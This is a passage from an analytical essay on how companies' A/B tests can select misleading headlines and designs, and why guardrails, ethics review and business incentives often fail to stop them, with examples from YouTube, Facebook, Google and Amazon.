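Rules on what may enter a test take less effort, because they keep false headlines out before a test can select them. YouTube requires videos in its title tests to follow its general rules. Its *Spam Policy* prohibits "maliciously misleading titles" that trick people into clicking on a video that does not deliver what the title promised. The word "maliciously" may leave a gap, since a creator who tests three titles and keeps the winner may have had no malice. The standard in the 2024 announcement avoided this difficulty because it depended only on whether the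 video delivered on its title. Companies can also improve the candidate headlines, as Wang, Sudhir and Zhou did by training a headline model on explanations of why headlines succeed.

Ethics review of experiments is a weaker safeguard against misleading winners. Reviewers normally consider whether an experiment could harm its participants. They might reasonably approve a two-week test of a slightly confusing label, because it exposes few people to a small risk. Most of the harm comes later, when the company shows the winning label to everyone. To prevent it, reviewers would also have to review the launch and know what users in the test had believed. OpenAI's new launch rules at least apply to the release of a model, and let testers' concerns outweigh good A/B test results.

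Recent evidence does not show how well any of these checks work against deception. Sigerson and colleagues judge short tests by how well they predict long-term business results, such as the number of daily users. No company appears to have published how many misleading test winners its guardrails stopped or missed.

### Why a company may notice and do nothing

Google decided to show fewer ads after its experiments showed that it was losing money, because people who had learned to ignore ads clicked on fewer of them. A company has much less reason to act when only its users are harmed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that changed their ads. Hiding 82% of the ads increased time on the platform by only 6%.

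In a much longer Facebook experiment, a random group of users saw no ads in their feeds. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* reports no significant difference between how much users with and without ads valued the service. Perhaps most people do not mind the ads much. But if people hardly react to ads they see on every visit, they are even less likely to leave over a deception they have not noticed.

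Delay has a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues write that launch decisions typically rest on one or two weeks of data, and team goals on 6 to 12 months of data. Suppose a misleading design earns $10 million in its first year and then loses $4 million a year for three years as customers leave. The company ends up $2 million worse off, but the team that launched it meets its annual goal. A manager who removed the design in its first year would give up revenue that year, and a successor might get the credit for avoiding the later losses.

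A publisher that gives up clickbait on its own may also lose readers to competitors that keep it, which is one reason to want a common standard. Upworthy released the code for its attention minutes metric so that other publishers could use it. A platform's ranking penalty has the advantage of changing the incentive for all publishers at once.

Companies have acted most readily when the remedy also helped the business. YouTube accepted 20% fewer views in 2012, but viewing time rose immediately, and it told creators that more viewing meant more opportunities for revenue. But Amazon withdrew its clearer Prime screens when subscriptions fell, and Meta capped the revenue it would lose by vetting suspicious advertisers.
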